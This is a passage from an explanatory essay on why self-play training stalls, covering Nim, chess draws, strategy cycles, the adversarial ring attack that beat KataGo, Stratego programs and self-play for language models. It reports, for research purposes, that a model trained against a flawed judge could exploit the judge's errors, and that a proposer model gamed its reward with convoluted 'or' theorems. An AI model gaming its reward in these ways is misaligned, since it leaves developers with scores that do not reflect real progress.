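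They trained AlphaZero-style programs on games starting with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The network reads the heaps in sequence.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Rating during training | Positions where the value estimate names the right winner | Accuracy of the network's first-choice move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | rose quickly | 90% | well above random choice |
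| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | rose more slowly | just over 60% | closer to random choice |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | largely flat after about 420 rounds | about 50% | almost the same as random choice |

A program that always predicted a win would also be right 90% of the time with five heaps, because by the strategy above the player to move is winning in exactly 90% of the positions. With seven heaps, it would be right about 94% of the time. Self-play would not have taught the networks even this, because the two players alternate, so about half the positions in each game are labeled as wins and half as losses. The accuracy of the moves is better evidence of what the networks learned, and with seven heaps the network was hardly better than choosing moves at random.

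The training loop breaks down when the search finds no better moves for the network to learn. With seven heaps, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the opening moves and values close to zero to the positions they led to. A search of more than four million simulations then did not identify any of the three winning moves, and searches during training used only 100.

False confidence can have the same effect. In a five-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network gave a 97.4% probability to removing eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses, while removing seven wins. The search's exploration bonus for a move is proportional to the network's probability for it, so the search visited the winning move only about once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. Yet the same network gave 97.9% to the winning move in the opening position. Zhou and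 Riis distinguish a "champion", which gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position.

The researchers ran two further experiments to isolate the cause. In the first, they replaced the five-heap network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network had, which suggests that the network was the main obstacle. In the second, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is to remove one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds. This shows that the code and the board representation worked. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because removing one counter is an easy rule to learn for other reasons too.

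Neither experiment covered seven heaps, where the program also had far less practice per position. If each round used 100 games, as the description implies, 420 rounds of games averaging about 16 moves would produce around 670,000 positions, including repeats, or only about one for every possible position. The study therefore doesn't rule out success with more training or another type of network, and Zhou and Riis don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero can't master Nim. It does show that the program's rating levelled off far below perfect play, even though the game's perfect strategy can be stated in two sentences.

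The plateau could also occur in games other than Nim. Every finite impartial game, meaning one in which both players always have the same moves available, is equivalent to a Nim heap if the last player to move wins. Chess is not impartial, but in some positions having to move is a disadvantage, and the number of spare moves decides the result. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on one such position that mimics a small game of Nim. Its network gave 50.4% to a losing move, but the search corrected this after a few simulations. Search can make up for this weakness in the network as long as there are few spare moves to count.

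Riis's remedy is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to *NIM*, from Queen Mary University of London, a network that sees only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one that sees both can learn a local rule for restoring the balance that the last move upset. This is easier than calculating parity from scratch, but it works only if the previous position was balanced. The remedy also depends on someone knowing what kind of help the game requires. Zhou and Riis suggest adding a module for exact logical operations, but the program would then have to learn when to use it.

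### When most games are drawn

Self-play can also run short of informative results. If two equal players draw a fraction d of their games, each wins (1 − d)/2. With results of +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0, and the variance is

(1 − d)/2 · 1² + d · 0² + (1 − d)/2 · (−1)² = 1 − d.

If wins, draws and losses are scored as 1, 0 and −1, and 98% of games are drawn, a network that predicts a draw in every position has an average squared error of 0.02. Even perfect predictions could reduce the value term of the training loss by no more than that. Drawn games produce no correction to a prediction of exactly 0. The term that trains the move probabilities doesn't shrink in the same way, so it may come to dominate the updates unless the developers change the relative weights of the two terms.

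Lower variance also means less noise, but the differences the network has to learn shrink even faster than the noise. Suppose one move leads to an even position, and a better one leads to a position from which the player wins 60% of the decisive games. Without draws, the better move leads by 0.2 in expected result. If a fraction d of games are drawn, it leads by 0.2 · (1 − d), which is 0.004 at 98% draws. The lead has then fallen by a factor of 50, but the standard deviation of the results has fallen only by a factor of about 7, so it takes roughly 50 times as many games to detect the difference.

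The search has the same problem. The next table shows how it would divide 800 simulations between these two moves if the network gave each a probability of 50%, k were 1, and every simulation of a move returned that move's true average result.

| Draw rate | Variance of the result | Games needed for 20 decisive results | Lead of the better move | Better move's share of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
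| 0% | 1.00 | 20 | 0.200 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 40 | 0.100 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 200 | 0.020 | 63% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 53% |

The network trains on the probabilities in the last column. With no draws, one search raises the better move's probability from 50% to 92%. At a 98% draw rate, the same search raises it only to 53%, even with perfect value estimates, because the exploration bonus outweighs the move's small lead in value. Realistic errors in those estimates could easily reverse the order of the moves.

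These figures are calculated, not measured in a training run. Training games include random moves and noise, so they should produce more decisive results than matches between the same programs. Adding more randomness would produce even more of them, but the results would partly reflect blunders the program would not make in a match.

Unbalanced openings, which engine testers use to reduce draws, could also help in training. In 2019, Leela Chess Zero's developers planned to generate a few hundred thousand training games from a fixed set of openings and see whether their network improved. Some of the project's followers objected to abandoning the normal starting position. The drawback is that the program trains partly on positions it may never reach in its own games.

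Developers can also get more information from each result. The small test50 network predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. These probabilities distinguish a dead draw from a sharp position that either side is equally likely to win, although both have an average result of 0. According to Leela Chess Zero, test50 was the only run in its series to gain strength over the baseline, but it included several other changes, so the gain may not have come from the new prediction.

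A later run, test52, mixed the search's evaluation of a position into the training target, so the target for a position from a drawn game was no longer always 0. It was about as strong as test51, which had been slightly weaker than test50. Mixing in the evaluation makes the target less noisy but brings back the program's own errors, which the game result would have corrected.

Go offers a richer signal, because every finished game has a score. A mistake that loses two points changes the score even in a game won by twenty, and KataGo trains on the score as well as the winner. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post by the trading firm that sponsored some of the training, credits this for KataGo's strength in handicap games, where it starts far behind and must find good moves in nearly lost positions. Chess has no comparable score, so developers would have to invent one, and a program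 might then learn to win material even when doing so hurts its chances of winning the game.

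## Cycles and blind spots from playing only oneself

Self-play can also raise a program's rating without making it any better against other opponents. In the simplest case, version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock 80% of the time and the other two choices 10% each. Training against it produces version 2, which plays paper 80% of the time and scores 74.5% against version 1, with ties counting as half. Version 3 favours scissors and beats version 2 by the same score, and version 4 favours rock, which makes it identical to version 1.

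A score of 74.5% corresponds to a gap of 186 Elo points. If the developers rate each version only by its match with the one before, version 100 will be rated about 18,400 points above version 1, although the two play identically. The rating would keep rising as long as training continued. If all hundred versions played one another, their ratings would be almost equal, because each version would beat about a third of the others and lose to about a third.

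Every version is also easy to beat. An opponent that always plays paper scores 85% against the version that favours rock. The only safe strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which holds any opponent to an average of 50%. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A strategy's exploitability is how far the best counter-strategy can score above that equilibrium result. In this example, exploitability is 35 percentage points for each of the hundred versions and zero for the even mixture.

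Perfect play in chess or Go needs no randomness, because both players see the whole board. Imperfect players can still form cycles. One version may learn an attack, the next may learn a defence that leaves a weakness elsewhere, and a third may exploit that weakness but lose the ability to stop the original attack.

### How far self-play ratings can mislead

Self-play ratings can be too high because a program learns to beat opponents that share its habits, and chance can inflate them further. To pass AlphaGo Zero's test, a new network had to score over 55% in 400 games against the best network so far. A candidate exactly as strong as that network would pass about 2% of the time, and its result would imply a gain of at least 35 rating points. A developer who tested 1,000 such candidates and added up the gains from those that passed would record about 700 points of progress, even though the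 program had not improved. DeepMind's published ratings avoid this error because they include outside opponents.

In small games, the inflation seems slight. Jones's Hex programs improved a little faster when measured against one fixed opponent than when they all played one another. Neumann and Gros found almost the same exponent for network size in Connect Four when they used only opponents built from a perfect solver.

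Go provides a much worse case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs in the world. Judged on those games alone, it would be about 600 Elo points stronger than KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs.

### Spinning tops

The frequency of such cycles may depend on the players' skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that cycles are plentiful among middling strategies and rare among the best. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents general skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The top narrows towards perfect play because strong players have fewer weaknesses to exploit. It also narrows at the bottom because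 few strategies lose to everyone.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is wide by treating early moves as a code. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then 2ⁿ strategies can each encode a different number in their moves, and the two players can steer the game to the result a table assigns to that pair of numbers. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

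In the cycle that the proof constructs, each strategy beats every earlier one, except that the last loses to the first. A program could therefore beat all its previous versions at every step until the last, then lose to the version it started from. But these strategies often lose on purpose, and Czarnecki and colleagues concede that nobody would play them in earnest. The proof shows that enormous cycles exist, but not that self-play enters them.

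The narrow top is a hypothesis, supported by samples of strategies from nine games. To measure the width, the researchers computed an equilibrium among all the sampled strategies, set aside the strategies it used, and repeated the process with the rest. As expected, these groups were large at middling skill and small near the top. But the result depends on which strategies are sampled, and a sample from ordinary players and programs would probably miss a strategy as odd as the one that beat KataGo.

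*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports many cycles among human players rated 1,300 to 1,700, the levels where most people play, and suggests that these cycles are one reason players get stuck there.

The shape also affects training. Suppose the strategies fall into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles lie within a layer. A program keeps a fixed-size population of past strategies and replaces one whenever it finds a new strategy that beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches the top layer if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies.

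If that layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a program that keeps only its latest version can cycle through them forever. Keeping all three prevents this, because a strategy that beats all of them must come from a higher layer. The population therefore needs to be largest at middling skill and can shrink as play improves.

This size is sufficient but often larger than necessary. A population of only rock and paper would already force the program into a higher layer, since none of rock, paper and scissors beats both. In the chess study's test on human data, the smallest population that worked did not always match the size of the largest group. In Go, a population large enough to satisfy the theorem in the layer with the long cycles would be too large to store, so developers have to rely on training to avoid most of that layer's strategies.

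### Training against past versions and exploiters

An older remedy is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each new version plays the best reply to the average of all past opponents. If a program starts with rock and switches whenever two replies are equally good, it plays paper twice, then scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. After 99 rounds, it has played rock 34 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times.

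The average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, but the latest version never does. Each new version always plays a single choice and is as easy to beat as the earlier ones. To get close to equilibrium play, the program has to play the average, for example by picking one of its past versions at random before each game. Training against old versions and then using only the newest one does not guarantee this result.

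*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes the more elaborate population used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Players build armies that they hide from each other, and many types of army beat one type and lose to another. AlphaStar first learned from human games, then trained in a league with three kinds of learner.

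The main agents, which were meant to become the final players, trained against themselves and stored versions of every agent in the league. They played most often against the opponents they were least likely to beat. One way to do this is to weight each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the main agent's chance of beating it. If the main agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and it plays 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against them.

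Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter could be useless against other opponents. The league kept copies of exploiters as permanent opponents so that a main agent could not fix a weakness and later forget the fix. Exploiters also periodically restarted from the network trained on human games, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses. With this method, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on StarCraft's public ladder.

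Much of a league's compute goes to players that nobody will ever use, and the league can protect the main agents only from weaknesses that some exploiter finds. A single learner can also reach a high level. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players see only part of the map. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

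In a shorter account of the same work, Straka and Schmid write that they dropped population-based self-play and several other techniques that earlier programs had used. Their strongest player was still consistently a network whose parameters were a running average over recent training, weighted toward the latest updates. This averaging may smooth out some of the swings between versions, though it is not the same as choosing among old versions at random. The results against humans do not show how the program would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

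### The attack on KataGo

Ordinary AlphaZero-style training has no exploiters, so Wang and colleagues built one for KataGo. They froze a copy of the program and trained an adversary on games against it, using only the adversary's own moves as training examples. In normal self-play, the search uses the same network to choose moves for both players. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. For this, they had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need access to its parameters.

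The adversary started from random play and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers had it play an early version first. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. These wins are little evidence about KataGo's judgement of positions, because they depend on how computer Go counts territory. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary.

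The new adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Against the version with the passing rule, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

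The attack still won 72% of the time against the original version of KataGo when KataGo ran ten million simulations, far more than it needs to outplay any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Extra search helped KataGo surprisingly little, probably because the search relies on the same network to judge the ring. According to Wang and colleagues, the attack also worked on other leading Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer and win consistently.

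Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. If Go's strategies fall into the layers described above, all three players must belong to the same layer, because cycles cannot span layers. Wang and colleagues point out that this is more non-transitivity than the spinning-top account predicts at such a high level. The top of Go may be wider than the account implies, or KataGo may have been much further from perfect play than its results against humans and other programs suggested.

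The evidence strongly supports the second explanation. A perfect player would average at least 50% against any opponent, and KataGo scored about 3% against the attack. That is also far below the 25% that Regan requires of a "top-class" strategy, a standard he thinks the best chess engines may meet. Before the attack, many people might have expected KataGo to meet it too.

The weakness would barely affect an ordinary rating curve. Strong programs seldom build or attack such rings when they play one another, so these positions have almost no effect on their results. KataGo could gain hundreds of rating points, or reach a plateau, and still misjudge them.

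### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program, a better test than replaying the old attack. The table shows how many simulations the defended program ran per move.

| Defence | Attacker | Simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
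| Extra positions, network of December 2023 | new attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, network of December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, network of May 2024 | attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
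| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence himself. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary, but new attackers beat them with rings of other shapes. One attacker exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then recapture one, although the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. Training that attacker took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

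For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. This setup resembles a small league with one exploiter at a time. With 256 simulations per move, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained on, and it continued to beat the earlier ones.

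The separately trained attacker still won 81% of its games at 512 simulations, though it was trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute. Its rings differed in size and in the stones inside them from those in earlier attacks. A human could handle these variations just as easily, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. The defence worked better when KataGo searched more, and the attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 simulations. The last attacker in the series, trained with 26% of the defended program's compute, did much better at high simulation counts.

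Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, which limited the number of variations KataGo could practise on. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a tool that uses less compute. It searches for many different situations in which a program does badly, and it does not need to train an adversary. A tool of this kind could supply more varied training positions if it worked in Go, though a more efficient search alone would not ensure that KataGo learned the general idea.

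The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move but was just as vulnerable.

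With the convolutional design ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely one. Two copies of a program that both evaluate a ring as safe have no reason to attack it, so their games don't expose the mistake. Confirming this argument by elimination would require training a comparable Go program with a league or another method and showing that it resists new attackers. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better, but their result gives little reason to expect that KataGo's switch to transformers in August 2026 will solve the problem by itself.

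### Stratego

A better training method can also raise the level at which self-play stalls. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent usually learns a piece's rank only when it fights. As in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player is easy to exploit. A bluff loses value as the opponent comes to expect it, so the best strategy has to mix its choices.

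*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program trained entirely through self-play and without search. The training method penalizes departures from a reference strategy, lets the program settle, then makes the new strategy the reference and repeats. The penalty damps the cycling that plain self-play produces. According to the paper, the method converges to an approximate equilibrium "instead of 'cycling' around it".

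DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third in that year's ranking, according to figures from the paper quoted in the forum discussion *deepmind on stratego an imperfect information game*. This did not show that it was better than the very best players. It trained for two to three months on 1,024 nodes of Google's processors, which would cost an estimated $3–4.5 million at 2025 prices.

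*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) reported a much stronger program, Ataraxos. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). In Ataraxos, one network arranges the pieces before the game and another chooses moves, and both learn through self-play. A third network estimates the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved.

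To choose each move, Ataraxos uses those estimates to generate likely arrangements and tries its possible moves against them, according to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026). This lets it search without going through every arrangement the opponent might have. The developers also pushed the program to vary its arrangements and moves during training so that it would not commit to one strategy early.

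Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) puts the cost of training Ataraxos at less than $8,000, for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and four days on four more. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself. According to Root.cz's *AI poráží nejlepšího hráče hry stratego*, DeepNash had played 34 times as many, or about 5.5 billion.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with a record 15 Dutch titles. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, for a score of 85%. That corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although 20 games leave a wide margin of error. It also won 39 games and lost 2 against top-level players at the world championship. In Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with fewer pieces, it beat three world champions.

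DeepNash's level was therefore a limit of its method, not of Stratego or of self-play in general. Ataraxos got further with only 3% as many games, so DeepNash was not held back by a lack of games. The two systems differ in several ways, including the training algorithm, the search and the estimates of hidden pieces, and the match results cannot show how much each contributed. Newer hardware may also account for some of the cost saving.

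The Niemeijer match tested for blind spots more than most matches do. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the developers' archive of the games, reports that the program kept the same strategy throughout and that Niemeijer knew it would not adapt. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses. But a person can try far fewer ideas in 20 games than an adversary can when it trains against a copy of the program. KataGo was also far stronger than human professionals when its adversary found the ring attack.

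## Self-play in language models that set their own problems

In Go and Stratego, the rules set up the game and determine who wins. A language model that trains on mathematics or programming has no such rules, so it needs a source of problems and a way to check the answers. A fault in either can stop progress long before the model has mastered the subject.

When a Go program trains by self-play, its opponent improves with it, so the games stay evenly matched. Language models also lose this advantage when they train on a fixed list of problems, which doesn't get harder as they improve. Once a model can solve the easier problems, the rest may be too hard for it to learn from, because reinforcement learning works by making rewarded answers more likely. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail more than 99.9% of the time, leaving no rewarded answer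 to reinforce.

Verifiers are easiest to find in formal subjects. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, and software can run a program against tests. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that most of it deals with such subjects. Elsewhere, a language model usually has to act as the judge. Yu and colleagues tested several models on 150 samples that could mislead a judge through length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the right answer 54% of the time, about the same as guessing, and 75% of the time when given written criteria. A model trained against such a judge could raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

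### SPIN stops at the human answers

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs neither new problems nor a verifier. It uses a fixed set of prompts with human-written answers. In each round, the model from the previous round writes its own answer to every prompt, and training teaches the new model to favour the human answer over the old model's. If x is a prompt, y the human answer and y′ the old model's answer, training increases

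λ log(p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)) − λ log(p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer, and λ is a constant. The new model can increase this quantity by making the human answer more probable than before or the old model's answer less probable. The opponent improves from round to round, as in a board game, but the human answer always counts as the winner.

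This fixes the end point. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that if every round reaches its exact optimum, the new probabilities are proportional to

p_old^(1−α) · p_human^α,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The distance to the human data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), then shrinks by at least the fraction α in each round.

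Suppose people give answer A to a question 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, while the model gives A only 20% of the time. With α = ½, the model's share of A rises to 50% after one round, then to 67%, 74% and 77%. The gains shrink from 30 percentage points to 17, 7 and 3 as the curve approaches the human share of 80%. The method sets the asymptote in this case, so more compute would only bring the model closer to the human answers, even if some of its own answers had been better.

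Li and colleagues also developed SPIF, a variant of SPIN that keeps the reward within fixed bounds. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 50,000 examples. Its average score on four standard benchmarks rose from 63.2 to 65.6 in the first round, 66.3 in the second and 66.7 in the third. When they ran six rounds, the score levelled off after the third. They take this plateau as confirmation that such methods have an upper limit. The plateau fits their theory, but the benchmarks don't measure how closely the model's answers match the training data, so the scores could have levelled off for another reason.

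In tests that Wang, Chen and colleagues report in *SPACE* (2025), SPIN's average score peaked in the second round of training and then fell. When the model's answer is identical to the human one, the two terms of SPIN's objective cancel, so every setting of the new model's parameters counts as equally good. Their method, also called SPACE, removes this instability by scoring human and model answers separately, but its target is still the human data.

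### Proposers and solvers

Proposer-solver methods train without human-written answers. The proposer writes problems, the solver tries to solve them, and both train on the results. Two well-known examples from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, start without human-written problems. Absolute Zero sets itself programming tasks, so it can check answers by running code. R-Zero has no outside verifier and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

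Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, set out R-Zero's rewards. The solver answers each problem several times, and p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The proposer receives

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. If five out of ten answers agree, the reward before the penalty is 1. If nine agree, it is 0.2, and if all ten agree, it is 0. The solver then trains on problems where p is close to ½, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for the others.

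The rewards keep the problems at the edge of the solver's ability, much as an equal opponent does in chess. But p measures how often the answers agree, not whether they are correct. If six of the ten answers contain the same mistake, training makes that mistake more common. A solver that always makes it will always agree with itself, so the problem will look too easy to set again.

Unlike SPIN's human answers, these rewards don't set a fixed end point. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that "in principle, nothing bounds" learning in self-play, but that existing methods plateau in practice.

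A narrow supply of problems is one likely cause of diminishing returns. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds of question each model produced. Without examples to work from, DeepSeek-V4 produced 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1. A set of 175 published examples contained 20.0 kinds, and a proposer that drew on the whole set produced 29.1. Starting with no data therefore reduces variety, at least, because the proposer writes the kinds of problems its earlier training made most familiar.

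Training on unverified answers also has diminishing returns. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, two models repeatedly trained on answers they had labelled themselves. The smaller model's average mathematics score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and the larger model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds added little or lowered the score, which Yu and colleagues attribute to errors building up in the labels.

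### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues tried to make self-play last longer by adding a third role. In their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver proves theorems in Lean, the proposer (which they call the conjecturer) writes practice theorems, and a guide judges whether those theorems are worth practising on. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

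The aim is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems, which range from school level to undergraduate mathematics. In each round, the proposer takes each unsolved target and writes a simpler theorem that might help with it. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each simpler theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, so that it doesn't keep training on problems it already solves reliably.

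The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers, one for difficulty and one for quality. If the solver proves a practice theorem in a fraction s of its attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s. It is 0 if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the quality score, the guide rates how relevant the theorem is to its target, from 0 to 5, and how complex its conclusion is, from 0 to 4. It also records whether any assumptions are redundant (1 for yes, 0 for no). The score is

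relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0, and it is always 0 if complexity is 3 or 4.

Suppose the solver proves a practice theorem in one of eight attempts, and the guide gives the theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundant assumptions. The difficulty score is 7/8 and the quality score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the reward is 5.25. If the solver had proved it in four of the eight attempts, the reward would be at most 3. An equally difficult theorem with a convoluted conclusion would earn nothing.

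The method sets its own problems, but with some human judgement built in. The guide doesn't learn during the run, and its standards came from Bailey and colleagues, who did a long trial run, looked through the practice theorems, and rewrote the guide's instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of flaw.

After 6.3 million attempts, the solver had proved more of the targets than a model nearly a hundred times its size, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, proved with four attempts at each. The small model had large advantages in this comparison. It had made about 1,600 attempts at every target over some 200 rounds, and one success was enough for a target to count as proved from then on. It had also trained on these same problems throughout. The result shows how far long training can take a small model on a fixed list of problems, but not that it is the better prover on new ones.

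The comparison with plain reinforcement learning, which trains the same solver on the targets alone, is more informative. Bailey and colleagues tested three versions and tuned the learning rate of each. The best one left 1,346 problems, about 40% of the set, unsolved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of these, roughly 130 problems, within 8 million attempts. Plain reinforcement learning scores zero on this group by definition, and a second run would probably solve a few of them by luck. The better evidence is that Self-Guided Self-Play had the higher overall score throughout the run. It also overtook STP, an earlier self-play method for Lean, after about a million attempts.

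The practice theorems seem to have helped the solver prove their targets. Bailey and colleagues examined the last 300 targets that the solver proved, looking at the rounds before each first success. More of the practice theorems written for a target were of suitable difficulty as that success approached. This would be expected if they served as stepping stones, but a solver that was improving for some other reason would also begin to prove easier related theorems shortly before the target itself.

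### Degenerate problems and entropy collapse

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version | Targets solved | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | fitted asymptote of 67.1% | practice theorems stayed similar in form to the targets |
| No guide | fitted asymptote of 65.5% | practice theorems became long and convoluted |
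| Proposer not trained | fewer than without the guide, more than plain reinforcement learning | the solver soon learned most of what the proposer could offer |
| No guide, and proposer never sees the targets | no more than plain reinforcement learning | many difficult theorems, none of them useful |
| Full method, solver trained with CISPO | about the same as CISPO alone | entropy collapse |

Without the guide, the proposer learned to make theorems difficult by joining many alternatives with "or". An invented example is "if x + 2 = 5, then x² = 10, or x is even, or x³ = 27". The last alternative holds, so the theorem is true, but the solver has to work out which one to prove. This lowers the solver's success rate and raises the proposer's reward, although the mathematics is trivial. The share of practice theorems with "or" in their conclusions rose to more than 80%, compared with fewer than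 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.

From about 4 million attempts onwards, the version without a guide produced many more theorems of suitable difficulty than the full method, but it still solved fewer targets. A developer who tracked only the proposer's reward, or the number of usable problems, would have concluded that training was going well. A self-play rating can mislead in the same way, by rising while the program goes round in a cycle.

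The guide contributed less than the method's name suggests. The full method's asymptote is 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning. If the 7% means percentage points, the guide accounts for 1.6 of them, and most of the rest comes from showing the proposer which targets are still unsolved. The guide might matter more in a longer run, because the worst practice theorems appeared late in this one.

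The other failure begins when the solver's entropy collapses and it writes almost the same proof every time. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option and the sum runs over all the options. With two equally likely options it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and with probabilities of 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it keeps raising the probability of answers that have already worked.

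The proposer gets no reward when the solver's attempts at a theorem are all the same. Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of proving a theorem and makes eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or 5.8%. If they are identical, the chance is 100%. The success rate is then always 0 or 1, and the proposer earns nothing for either, so it can't learn which theorems would be useful.

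CISPO is a popular training rule that compares each answer with the average of its group. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found that it had the best asymptote of the rules they compared. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, it was the worst of the three rules tested, with or without a proposer. A method with the best asymptote in one setting may therefore do badly in another. Bailey and colleagues note that CISPO might still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

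### How firm the 67.1% asymptote is

The asymptotes come from a curve that Khatri and colleagues had also used for reinforcement learning in language models. It is a sigmoid, or S-curve, when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

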